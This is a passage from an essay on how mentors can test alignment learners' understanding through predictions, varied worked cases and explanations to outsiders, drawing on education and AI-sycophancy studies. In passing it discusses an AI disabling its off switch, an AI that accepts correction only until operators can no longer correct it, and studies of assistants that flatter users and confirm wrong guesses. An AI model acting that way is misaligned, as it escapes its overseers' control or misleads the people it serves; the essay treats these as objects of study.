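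Christiano lets one plausible failure rule out a proposal because he is looking for a method that works even in the worst case. A learner trying to understand agency usually isn't looking for such a method, so when a step fails, the learner can write down where it failed and keep the idea, much as Christiano keeps several proposals and failure stories at once. A mentor still has to decide how long the learner should keep such an idea, and nobody has compared different answers.

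### When the mechanism is the illusion

A learner who is asked for steps will usually produce some, and may then be more confident. People lower their ratings of their own understanding when they notice gaps, so a learner who gives a smooth but false mechanism could keep the same rating. Learners can also get the steps from a chatbot and repeat them without using the banned word.

Some answers look like mechanisms but don't claim that anything happens. Wentworth noticed this when he asked trainees to turn an intuition into a mathematical conjecture, meaning a statement that certain properties follow from others. Many of them defined their concept precisely but didn't say what followed from it. A mentor who asks what would make such an answer fail will soon discover that nothing could.

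A mentor can also ask whether the same steps would explain the opposite outcome. The learner's four steps were meant to explain why an AI leaves its switch alone, but with different numbers they explain why it disables the switch. The conclusion therefore depended largely on numbers the learner hadn't mentioned. This question resembles Wentworth's test of whether a different formula would seem just as reasonable. A learner working alone can ask it too, perhaps by imagining an advisor asking it.

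The mentor's knowledge limits how many flaws this questioning can uncover. The mentor in the constructed exchange asked about an AI that has become certain, because other people had already published that objection. Towards_Keeperhood asked Harms a good question, but it did not expose the flaw in the formula. On a question nobody has worked out, the mentor and the learner may run out of objections at the same time and both go away satisfied.

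## Asking for predictions and worked cases

When a mentor and a learner have both run out of objections to an idea, they can still discover that it is wrong if the learner makes a prediction. The learner writes down an answer before anyone has worked it out, and then the two of them check it. Even without an experiment, there are several things a learner can predict:

- The verdict on a new case. The learner says whether a thermostat pursues a goal, and only then works out what their definition implies about it.
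- The result of a toy problem. The learner guesses which of two AIs a formula will score higher before doing the sums. Harms expected his formula to favour an obedient AI, and it favoured a ruinous one.
- The next objection. The learner writes down what a critic will say about an idea, then shows the critic the idea.
- The behaviour of a current AI system. Someone who thinks a language model in a grid is simply heading for the goal square would predict that it ignores a useless key, which the model that Arghal and colleagues tested did not always do.

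Some of these checks are stronger than others. The arithmetic of a toy problem and the behaviour of an AI system don't depend on what the learner or the mentor believes. Applying a definition to a new case only shows whether it agrees with the learner's own judgement, which may itself be wrong. Predicting an objection shows how well the learner knows the critic's views.

The order matters most when learners judge whether a case fits a concept. A learner who first works out that their definition makes a thermostat an agent will find it easy to decide that thermostats were agents all along.

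*MATS Models* (2022), Wentworth's account of how he trained researchers that summer, describes a related exercise in which trainees ask what evidence they should already see in the world if a theory is true. In a later run of the programme, trainees looked for the closest real-world analogy to an alignment proposal. For the proposal to have AIs debate each other in front of a judge, the analogy was a jury trial. Juries are far from perfect at reaching the truth, which Wentworth thinks is a bad sign for debate. Looking for existing evidence is quicker than running an experiment, but the learner already knows that juries make mistakes and can adjust the theory to fit without noticing.

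### Feeling able to predict

A prediction can turn out to be wrong even if the learner hasn't noticed a gap in their understanding. If they only rate their understanding of corrigibility, say at 5 out of 7, the rating can't be checked against an outcome. Trying to explain corrigibility may not lower the rating either, if the explanation is smooth but false.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) compared people's ratings with their predictions. Participants played private lenders on a website where a program estimated each borrower's risk of default. A table showed 16 borrowers at a time, with the details that had raised the estimate shaded red and those that had lowered it shaded blue. Participants could bring up more borrowers, or invent one and see the program's estimate. Forty people did this on a video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers did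 it alone.

After exploring the table, participants wrote an explanation of how the program made its estimates. They then answered eight questions about estimates they hadn't seen. Six asked which of five risk bands the program would put a borrower in, and two asked which of three borrowers it would rate the most or least risky. Someone guessing would get about 1.9 right. Finally, participants saw their scores. They rated their understanding out of 7 after each stage:

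| Stage | With a moderator | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the estimates without shading | (skipped) | 4.33 |
| Explored the shaded table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Wrote an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answered the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Saw their score | 3.73 | 3.64 |
| Average number right, out of 8 | 2.85 | 2.66 |

The shading made the people working alone feel that they understood the program better, yet they got less than one more question right than they would have by guessing. Seeing the score lowered people's ratings of their understanding in both groups, but answering the questions didn't. A learner who makes predictions about corrigibility and never finds out whether they were right may therefore feel just as confident as before.

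Writing an explanation made a reliable difference only when a moderator was present. Participants with a moderator spent about eleven minutes on the explanation on average, compared with seven for crowd workers working alone. A learner writing notes alone is probably more like the crowd workers.

The low scores don't prove that the first ratings were too high. Chromik and colleagues told participants that a 4 meant understanding which kinds of detail matter more, and only a 7 meant understanding how much each value counts and how the values interact. Somebody who deserved a 4 could easily choose the wrong risk band. The study also had no group that rated itself repeatedly without doing the tasks. But the people working alone lowered their ratings by about a point once they saw their scores, so they had evidently expected to do better.

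Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, measured how well people felt they could predict a system separately from how well they actually could. They wrote a questionnaire with six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", and tested it on 200 people who used a program that classified shapes. In a second study, also with 200 people, the program judged the sentiment of texts. The researchers varied whether it explained its answers and how random it was.

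The explanations changed how predictable people found the program, but not how often they predicted it correctly. Extra randomness made their predictions worse without making the program seem less predictable. Even so, people who felt able to predict the program tended to predict it better, while people who trusted it more tended to predict it less well. If the same is true of ideas, a learner should ask whether they can tell what a definition implies about the next case, rather than whether they find it convincing.

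A failed prediction doesn't always mean poor understanding. Someone who understands a fair die perfectly will still be wrong about most throws. On uncertain topics, the learner should give probabilities and compare them with the outcomes over a number of predictions.

Working on new cases can also correct an inflated feeling of understanding. In the first of two experiments in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, 244 physics students watched an explainer video on physics, and some then worked on a task that applied its content to an unfamiliar situation. Immediately afterwards, the students who did the task overestimated their understanding by 0.69 standard deviations less than those who only watched. Students who knew less to begin with were more likely to overestimate.

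The second experiment, with 175 participants, compared tasks of this kind with easier ones that only asked students to recall the video. Both worked about equally well in the long term, so the tasks helped, but their lasting benefit may not depend on the situation being new. Physics teachers can also tell a student whether an answer is right, which a mentor often can't do for a question about agency.

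The same paper argues that researchers can't measure this illusion by asking students to predict their own test scores, partly because students would need to know what the test involved. The illusion also includes believing that the explanation was correct, and a student can accurately judge that they understood a video even when its physics is wrong. A mentor should therefore ask the learner to predict something about the subject, because the answer to "Would you do well on a test about corrigibility?" is only another self-rating.

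Learners can practise predicting on problems where they can check the answer quickly. One of Wentworth's exercises is to estimate how long each part of a program will take and then run it. In another, small groups work out where a metal ball will land after rolling off a toy-car track, and try to catch it in a cup on the first attempt. *Optimistic assumptions, longterm planning and cope* describes giving three young alignment researchers a level of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. They had to plan the whole solution and give a probability for each step before trying it.

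A learner can do the same with an argument. If it has five steps and the learner gives each a probability of 0.9, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability that all five hold is only about 0.59, which may surprise someone who felt sure of the conclusion. It is unclear whether getting better at predicting balls and puzzles makes anyone better at judging arguments about agency.

### Three cases that don't look alike

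Shimi summarised Wentworth's advice on clarifying a concept as formalising it for one application first and unifying later. Wentworth replied that this works well only if people actually go on to several applications and then unify the results. He generally doesn't expect a good account of a concept from fewer than three applications, and compares the process to triangulating a point on a map. He recommends starting with one application at a time because each makes certain requirements easy to see, and people can then carry those requirements over to the others.

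In a constructed example, a learner tries to define what it means for a system to pursue an outcome. They are thinking of a warehouse robot that takes boxes to a loading bay, and they write that a system pursues an outcome if it reaches that outcome from many different starting points, which the robot does.

Next they consider a stream. Before applying the definition, they write down that a stream does not pursue the sea. But water reaches the sea from almost anywhere in the hills, so the stream meets the definition. The learner adds that the system must find another route when something blocks the usual one, as the robot does when somebody moves a shelf. But a stream also finds another route after a landslide. The learner then notices that the robot will back out of a dead-end aisle, away from the loading bay it is trying to reach, whereas a stream won't run uphill out of a hollow. They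 add that the system must move away from its goal when that is the only way to reach it, which excludes the stream.

The third case is a guard dog asleep by a gate. The learner judges that the dog is keeping strangers out, but the definition refers to the route a system takes, and the dog isn't going anywhere. The robot and the stream both travel, so the learner had made travelling part of the definition without noticing. The dog's aim shows only in what it would do if a stranger came. It might, for example, leave the gate to head them off at the back door. The learner rewrites the definition to cover what a system would do if its current behaviour stopped producing the outcome.

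| Version of the definition | Robot (learner says yes) | Stream (learner says no) | Dog (learner says yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets there from many starting points | Yes | Yes | No |
| Also finds another route when blocked | Yes | Yes | No |
| Also moves away first if necessary | Yes | No | No |
| Would do so if its present behaviour stopped working | Yes | No | Yes |

An AI that would stop its operators from switching it off is like the sleeping dog if nobody has tried to switch it off yet. The first three versions could miss such an AI.

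If the learner had chosen a delivery drone as the second case and a self-driving taxi as the third, the first version would have passed every time. Wentworth looks for cases that feel as different as possible but still seem to involve the same phenomenon. In an exercise from *MATS Models*, people find three examples of a concept, such as stable equilibrium or an agent, that don't resemble any they have thought of before. He thinks this leads them to borderline cases, which show what the concept depends on. In the later run, each participant had ten minutes per concept, with a partner who asked for more concrete examples.

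Borderline cases are also where the method starts to fail. People may disagree about whether a plant root growing around a stone towards water is pursuing the water. If the definition implies that it is and the learner had answered that it isn't, either the definition or the learner's answer could be wrong.

The number three is a rule of thumb from one researcher's experience. It also doesn't quite fit Wentworth's own story about Claude Shannon, in which a single application, sending messages efficiently, is enough to produce the right formula. Perhaps one application is sometimes enough to find a concept, and people use the others to confirm that they have found it.

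### Predicting an advisor's reply

Learners can also imagine what an absent mentor would say. *Shoulder Advisors 101*, a primer by a former instructor at the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, discusses keeping a mental copy of someone whose advice one values. The instructor had heard from a surprising number of people that the idea was useful and stayed useful. Before showing slides to his mentor, James Chua, a MATS fellow in 2023, also asked the mentor's other collaborators to predict what the mentor would say, then improved his plots and ran more experiments.

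In 2022, Wentworth made this a formal part of his training. His group of about a dozen spent two days on an exercise to "train a shoulder John" and a third day doing the same with Yudkowsky. The trainees received intensive feedback, and Wentworth told them the purpose was to build a model of him. A learner can test such a model by writing down the reply they expect and comparing it with the real one. An unexpected reply may contain an objection the learner would have missed alone.

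Wentworth estimated that newcomers usually take about five years to get from their first bad idea to work that might plausibly be useful. He had a "very tentative and subjective impression" that the summer programme had saved the typical participant about three of those years, meaning that participants were proposing projects about as good as those of someone three years further on.

This is Wentworth's opinion of his own students. He had no comparison group, and he based the five-year figure on what he called very limited data. Participants had also argued in teams, searched for flaws in alignment proposals and been encouraged to change projects, so nobody can tell how much imagining an advisor helped. Wentworth thought this exercise was relatively demanding and that most groups shouldn't copy it.

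The biggest problem is that Wentworth judged the projects himself, and the trainees had been learning to predict his opinions. Trainees who can predict his objections can avoid proposing things he would object to, so their projects would look better to him even if they understood alignment no better than before. A fairer test would have researchers who disagree with Wentworth rate the proposals without knowing who wrote them.

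One reader raised a similar concern about the exercise, arguing that alignment research has probably suffered on average because too many people built a mental model of Yudkowsky and ended up thinking in a crude version of his concepts. Wentworth replied that he had presented the exercise as building a model of him so that participants would keep it separate from their own views. Several times, he had disagreed with a participant who turned out to have predicted his objection and still held their own opinion.

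Those conversations are encouraging, though they come from a teacher's memory of his own students. A learner can more easily separate the mentor's view from their own by writing down both the answer they expect from the mentor and the answer they would give. If the two are always the same, the learner may have stopped forming their own view.

Wentworth usually gives trainees very little feedback on the content of their ideas, because he doesn't want them to defer to him and thinks people should mostly work with their peers to find flaws. Another reader pointed out that it is easier to question a paper that dismisses an idea than a mentor who does so in person.

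Learning to predict a mentor is a fast way to learn the subject if the mentor is right, but the learner also learns to predict the mentor's mistakes, like the students who learned from the video about stored force. Experts can be overconfident about their own explanations, so a mentor's certainty isn't enough to show that the mentor is right. Predicting two mentors who disagree would help, because the learner then has to find the step where their reasoning starts to differ.

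### Right predictions from wrong explanations

A person can also predict correctly for a bad reason. One of Chromik and colleagues' participants decided that the program's estimates followed the borrower's credit history, whatever the other details were. After looking at more borrowers, the participant found one that broke the rule. Anyone who had stopped sooner could have kept getting some predictions right while relying on a false rule.

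To distinguish two explanations, a mentor has to ask about a case where their predictions differ. Suppose a learner says that a warehouse robot is trying to reach the loading bay, when it is following a painted line that leads there. Both explanations predict that the robot will arrive tomorrow. Their predictions differ only if the line is moved, so a hundred correct predictions on ordinary days do very little to show which explanation is right. The mentor can ask the learner to name the rival explanation, then describe a case where the two predictions would differ.

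It can be hard to set up a case where different motives would lead an AI to act differently. An AI that wants its operators to be able to correct it and one that is only waiting until they can't will both accept correction now, so a learner who predicts that behaviour hasn't shown which of the two they are dealing with. A toy problem can still help, because the learner can write down both AIs' scoring rules and calculate when their choices would differ, but the calculation doesn't show which rule a real system follows.

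## Asking the learner to explain to an outsider

A mentor who works on alignment can follow a poor explanation because they already know the argument. If a learner says that an AI "will defer because it's uncertain about the reward", the mentor may supply the missing steps without noticing. An outsider, who doesn't share the vocabulary, can't do this. They will either ask what the AI is uncertain about and why that would stop it from acting, or fail to follow the explanation. Either way, the learner finds out that the explanation was incomplete.

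### What speakers think listeners hear

In 1990, Elizabeth Newton, a doctoral student in psychology at Stanford, asked people to choose from a list of 25 well-known songs, such as "Happy Birthday to You", and tap out the rhythm on a table for a listener to identify. The tappers predicted that listeners would identify half of the songs, but listeners identified only three of 120, or 2.5%.

The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and found it hard to imagine hearing only knocks. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. A colleague is like a listener who has already seen the song's title and hears the tune too, so neither person notices how little the taps conveyed.

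These figures come from retellings of Newton's dissertation. The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners* gives the number of songs, and a web note with the same title gives the tappers' prediction. Speech conveys far more than tapping, so the experiment can't show how much an outsider misses in a talk about corrigibility. The curse of knowledge may also be weaker than early experiments suggested. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt ran seven large experiments on one form of it, in which adults' own knowledge affects their judgement of what a less informed person believes. They found an effect in the same direction as the original but less than half the size.

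### Preparing, explaining and answering questions

Explaining to an outsider may also teach the learner something. Fiorella (2023), in *Learning by Teaching*, separates teaching into preparing, explaining and interacting with the listener, because each can affect learning differently. In *Learning by Preparing‐to‐Teach and Teaching*, Keiichi Kobayashi combined the results of 28 studies. Students who studied in order to teach did better than those who simply studied, by 0.35 standard deviations. The advantage was 0.56 for students who prepared and then taught, about the same as the benefit of self-explanation.

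Kobayashi (2019), in *Interactivity*, then separated face-to-face teaching from indirect teaching, such as recording a video or writing an explanation. All the effects below are relative to students who studied without expecting to teach:

| What students did | Effect | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared to teach indirectly | 0.27 | 18 |
| Prepared to teach face to face | 0.50 | 10 |
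| Taught indirectly without preparing to | 0.23 | 2 |
| Prepared and taught indirectly | 0.48 | 12 |
| Prepared and taught face to face | 0.84 | 4 |

The largest effect comes from only four comparisons, whose results varied widely. But a later meta-analysis of 39 studies, Kobayashi (2024), also found that preparing matters. The effect was 0.48 for students who taught after expecting to, and −0.02 for students who taught without expecting to. Students who prepared and taught also did better than those who only prepared, by 0.38, so preparation doesn't explain the whole benefit.

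A mentor has to choose between teaching the learner and testing them. A learner who has a few days' warning that they will face an outsider will probably learn more, but they can also use that time to patch holes in their explanation, perhaps with guesses. A learner who gets no warning will probably learn little, but the mentor will get a better idea of what they already understood.

Preparing to teach doesn't help everyone. Fiorella describes an experiment in which students who expected to teach probability became anxious and gained nothing. In another, preparing helped students who tried to connect the material with what they already knew, but not those who planned to summarise it.

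People also often just summarise when they explain. In *Tutor learning* (2008), Roscoe and Chi found that untrained tutors mostly repeated the source material. The tutors learned most when they checked their own understanding and worked out things the text hadn't stated. A learner can likewise explain corrigibility by reciting a definition and the shutdown-button example, without doing any new thinking.

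Learners may benefit more from explaining without notes. In an experiment that the British Psychological Society describes, students who taught from memory did better a week later than students who taught from a script. Students who only recalled the material did about as well as those who taught from memory, so recall may account for much of the benefit. Fiorella cites other experiments in which explaining worked better than recall.

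The benefits may also fade. Russ, Sibley and colleagues (2025), in *Does distributing non-interactive teaching contribute to learning*, had 317 secondary-school physics students either reread the material or explain it to an imaginary classmate. The students who explained it understood it better immediately afterwards, largely because of how complete their explanations were, but the researchers found no lasting effect. They also underestimated how much they knew, so a learner who feels discouraged after explaining something may understand more than they think.

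Questions from the listener seem to add to the benefit of explaining. Roscoe and Chi's tutors gave more thoughtful answers to questions that required an inference. Fiorella reports that tutors who answered questions learned more than people who recorded a video lecture, and that a question period after teaching also helped. But few experiments have made this comparison directly, and listeners rarely ask inference questions unprompted. Fiorella suggests giving them some, such as "Can you provide a concrete example of X?"

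Some evidence also counts against live listeners. In an experiment that Fiorella reviews, students who only imagined teaching learned more than those who taught another person. Learning and the Brain's *“Teaching” Helps Students Learn* describes another, in which students who explained to a camera gave much more thorough explanations, remembered more an hour later and felt less stress than those who explained to their peers. Just addressing an explanation to somebody may not help much either. In the self-explanation research that Clearing House Unterricht summarises, prompts to justify something to another person had an effect of 0.43, practically the same as prompts that named no audience.

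School tutoring combines all these parts over many sessions. *Examining the Academic Effects of Cross-Age Tutoring*, a meta-analysis of 32 studies in which older students taught younger ones, reports gains with effect sizes of 0.39 for the tutors and 0.33 for the students they taught. As with self-explanation, applying these results to open questions about agency is an inference.

### What an outsider can't catch

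An outsider is in a good position to notice undefined words and missing steps. Suppose a learner claims that a corrigible AI won't manipulate its operators. A nurse might ask whether persuading a reluctant patient to take their tablets counts as manipulation. The learner then has to explain how manipulation differs from persuasion. A colleague might not have asked, because alignment researchers use the word "manipulation" so often.

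The same nurse might be satisfied with a false argument. An outsider could follow all four steps of the argument that an unsure AI will let people switch it off, and be convinced, without asking about an AI that is certain and a person who makes mistakes. Harms's story about the queen and her pizza is also easy to explain, and nothing in it would lead a layperson to the flaw in his formula.

The learner might take the outsider's satisfaction as evidence that the argument is right. Kobayashi notes that listeners' reactions are often hard to interpret, and doubts that inexperienced teachers can make good use of them while teaching. A nod might mean that the listener understands, wants to hear more or wants the explanation to end. A live audience also has mixed effects on confidence. In one experiment that Kobayashi reviews, students who taught their peers gained self-esteem but became less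 sure of their own abilities.

### Choosing a human listener

A mentor can choose a listener based on what the learner most needs to find out. The comparisons below are inferences from research on tutoring, not results of an experiment with alignment learners.

A layperson is the best check on the learner's vocabulary, especially if they are willing to look ignorant. The main danger is that they will politely nod along at words they don't know, as many people do, particularly when the speaker is a friend. The mentor should therefore tell them that their job is to interrupt.

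A scientist from another field will usually interrupt more readily and ask how anyone would know whether the claim is true. But they may also fill gaps in the explanation with ideas from their own field. An economist may take "agent" to mean someone hired to act for somebody else, while the learner means anything that pursues outcomes, and each could wrongly think the other agreed. The mentor can reduce this risk by choosing a field that doesn't use the same words, or by asking the scientist to define the key terms before the conversation ends.

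A hostile expert knows the vocabulary, so they aren't an outsider and could fill gaps in the explanation, but they have little reason to do so charitably. Of these listeners, only they are likely to know the objections that have defeated similar ideas. Because the meeting may be stressful, it makes sense for the learner to try the explanation on a layperson first and meet the expert once the steps are clear.

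Experts can agree on how strong a critique is and still disagree about the conclusion, so the learner should pay more attention to which step the expert attacks than to whether the expert accepts the claim.

### An AI assistant as the listener

An AI assistant is a poor substitute for an outsider because it can fill gaps in the explanation with what it learned in training and tends to agree with the user. But it is always available, and a learner may find it less embarrassing to explain something badly to an assistant than to a person.

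*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports tests of GPT-5.4-mini with its default behaviour and with instructions that made it more or less agreeable. On three sets of questions with two possible answers, the default version agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% to 79.9% of the time, where about 50% would be neutral. The model also gave feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical work. When users said they had written the work themselves, the feedback became more positive in 79.5% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement reduced this to 64.4%, which is still not neutral.

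A learner might not like the stricter version. Two hundred people each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. Those who talked to the strict one rated their satisfaction 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the default, and found it less respectful. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the assistant expressed it. People became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the strict version and 3.6% with the default, but the overall test across versions narrowly missed statistical significance. Across all versions, average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, so even a strict assistant won't necessarily make a learner more doubtful.

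Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how an agreeable assistant can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. They asked 557 people to find a rule that the sequence 2-4-6 obeys. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. A chatbot then supplied the next sequence.

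Suppose the true rule allows any three even numbers from 2 to 20, including repeats, and a participant guesses "even numbers that go up by two" (this example is invented). Only 8 of the 1,000 possible sequences fit the guess, so a sequence chosen at random would disprove it 99.2% of the time. If the chatbot instead offers 8-10-12 because it fits the guess, the participant may treat it as a random example. A random example would have a 1 in 8 chance of being 8-10-12 under the guessed rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the true one, so it would make the guess 125 times more likely relative to the true rule. But the chatbot would have offered 8-10-12 under either rule, so the sequence is not evidence for the guess.

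Batista and Griffiths compared several kinds of chatbot, including these:

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The default chatbot did about as much harm as one instructed to confirm the guess. Most people given random sequences still failed to find the rule, but they became much less sure of their wrong guesses. More people in this group dropped out before giving a final rating (16.1%, against 1.8% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed), which may have affected the size of the fall in confidence.

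The game has a correct answer and takes about five minutes, unlike the question of what agency is. But a learner could run into the same problem by asking a chatbot for examples to test a definition. If the definition is based on a warehouse robot, the chatbot may suggest other vehicles, which fit it, rather than something like the sleeping guard dog. Asking for cases that break the definition should help, though in the experiment contradictory sequences worked less well than random ones.

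Learners can also ask the assistant to play a student who knows nothing. This could work because people sometimes work harder for a student than for themselves, which psychologists call the protégé effect. In an experiment that Kobayashi describes, people who taught a computer character learned more deeply when the researchers presented it as a student rather than as the person's own avatar. *Chrysalis* (2025) cites studies in which teaching a simulated student based on a language model improved people's learning.

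Language models are bad at pretending not to know things. *StudentSim* (2026) reviews work on the "competence paradox", in which a capable model's full abilities and habit of being helpful override its role as someone who knows only part of a subject. Teachers have also found simulated students too attentive, too sophisticated in their language and inconsistent from one reply to the next. *Too Smart for Its Own Good* (2026) examined 3,339 replies from simulated students in 130 conversations with human teachers, looking for "competence leakage", where a student shows knowledge it is not supposed to have.

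*Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) explores removing knowledge from the model, since a model that is only told to act like a novice tends to drift towards expert answers. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving* (2026) tests whether simulated students keep their misconceptions during a conversation. If the students give up their misconceptions just because the teacher objects, any explanation will look successful.

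An AI assistant is especially unsuitable for restating a learner's argument. Its training data may include the published arguments about the off switch, so it could turn a muddled explanation into a good one and return it as a summary. The learner would then think they had explained it well. An assistant is more useful for rehearsing the explanation. The learner can tell it to ask questions and withhold praise, and can say that somebody else wrote the explanation.

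### A procedure for mentors

The following procedure is a proposal based on this evidence, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. The learner writes down a claim and the steps that support it, in five steps or fewer, and gives the mentor a copy.
2. Using the seven-point scale from the original experiments, the learner rates how well they can explain the claim step by step. They also rate a second topic that they won't explain, and predict how many of the steps the listener will be able to restate.
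3. The learner explains the claim aloud to an outsider, without notes, while the mentor records it and stays silent.
4. The outsider asks questions, including at least one request for an example and one "What would happen if...?" They don't say whether they like the idea.
5. The learner rates both topics again.
6. The outsider restates the argument from memory, and the mentor compares it with the written steps.

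The learner should give the second ratings before hearing the restatement, or the rating will partly reflect how well the listener did. Each comparison would then provide a different piece of information:

| What happens | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Only the rating of the explained topic falls | The learner noticed a gap in that topic |
| Both ratings fall by about the same amount | The learner lost confidence in general |
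| The listener restates fewer steps than predicted | The learner misjudged what came across, like Newton's tappers |
| The listener adds a step the learner never mentioned | The listener filled a gap and wasn't much of an outsider |
| The rating rises but the restatement is poor | The conversation raised the learner's confidence without good reason |

Suppose the learner explains why an unsure AI will let people switch it off. They rate themselves 6, predict that the listener will restate all four steps, and rate themselves 6 again after the questions. The listener then says that the AI waits "because it has been taught to be polite", which leaves out the step in which the AI expects a better result from waiting.

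The mentor checks the recording. If the learner did explain that step, the listener may have forgotten it or found it too hard. If not, the mentor asks the learner to explain it now. If they can do so right away, they left it out because it seemed obvious, much as someone tapping out a song forgets that the listener can't hear the tune. If they can't, they had a gap in understanding that neither of their ratings showed. Ratings vary by chance, so the mentor shouldn't read too much into one set, and can repeat the exercise with a new listener when the restatement is poor.

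If the ratings hold steady and the listener restates every step, the learner has explained the argument clearly, but the argument could still be wrong. The mentor can then give the outsider's version to a hostile expert. It contains little jargon, so the expert will have fewer familiar words to read their own meaning into. If the expert finds a false step, the learner will have a plain sentence to correct.
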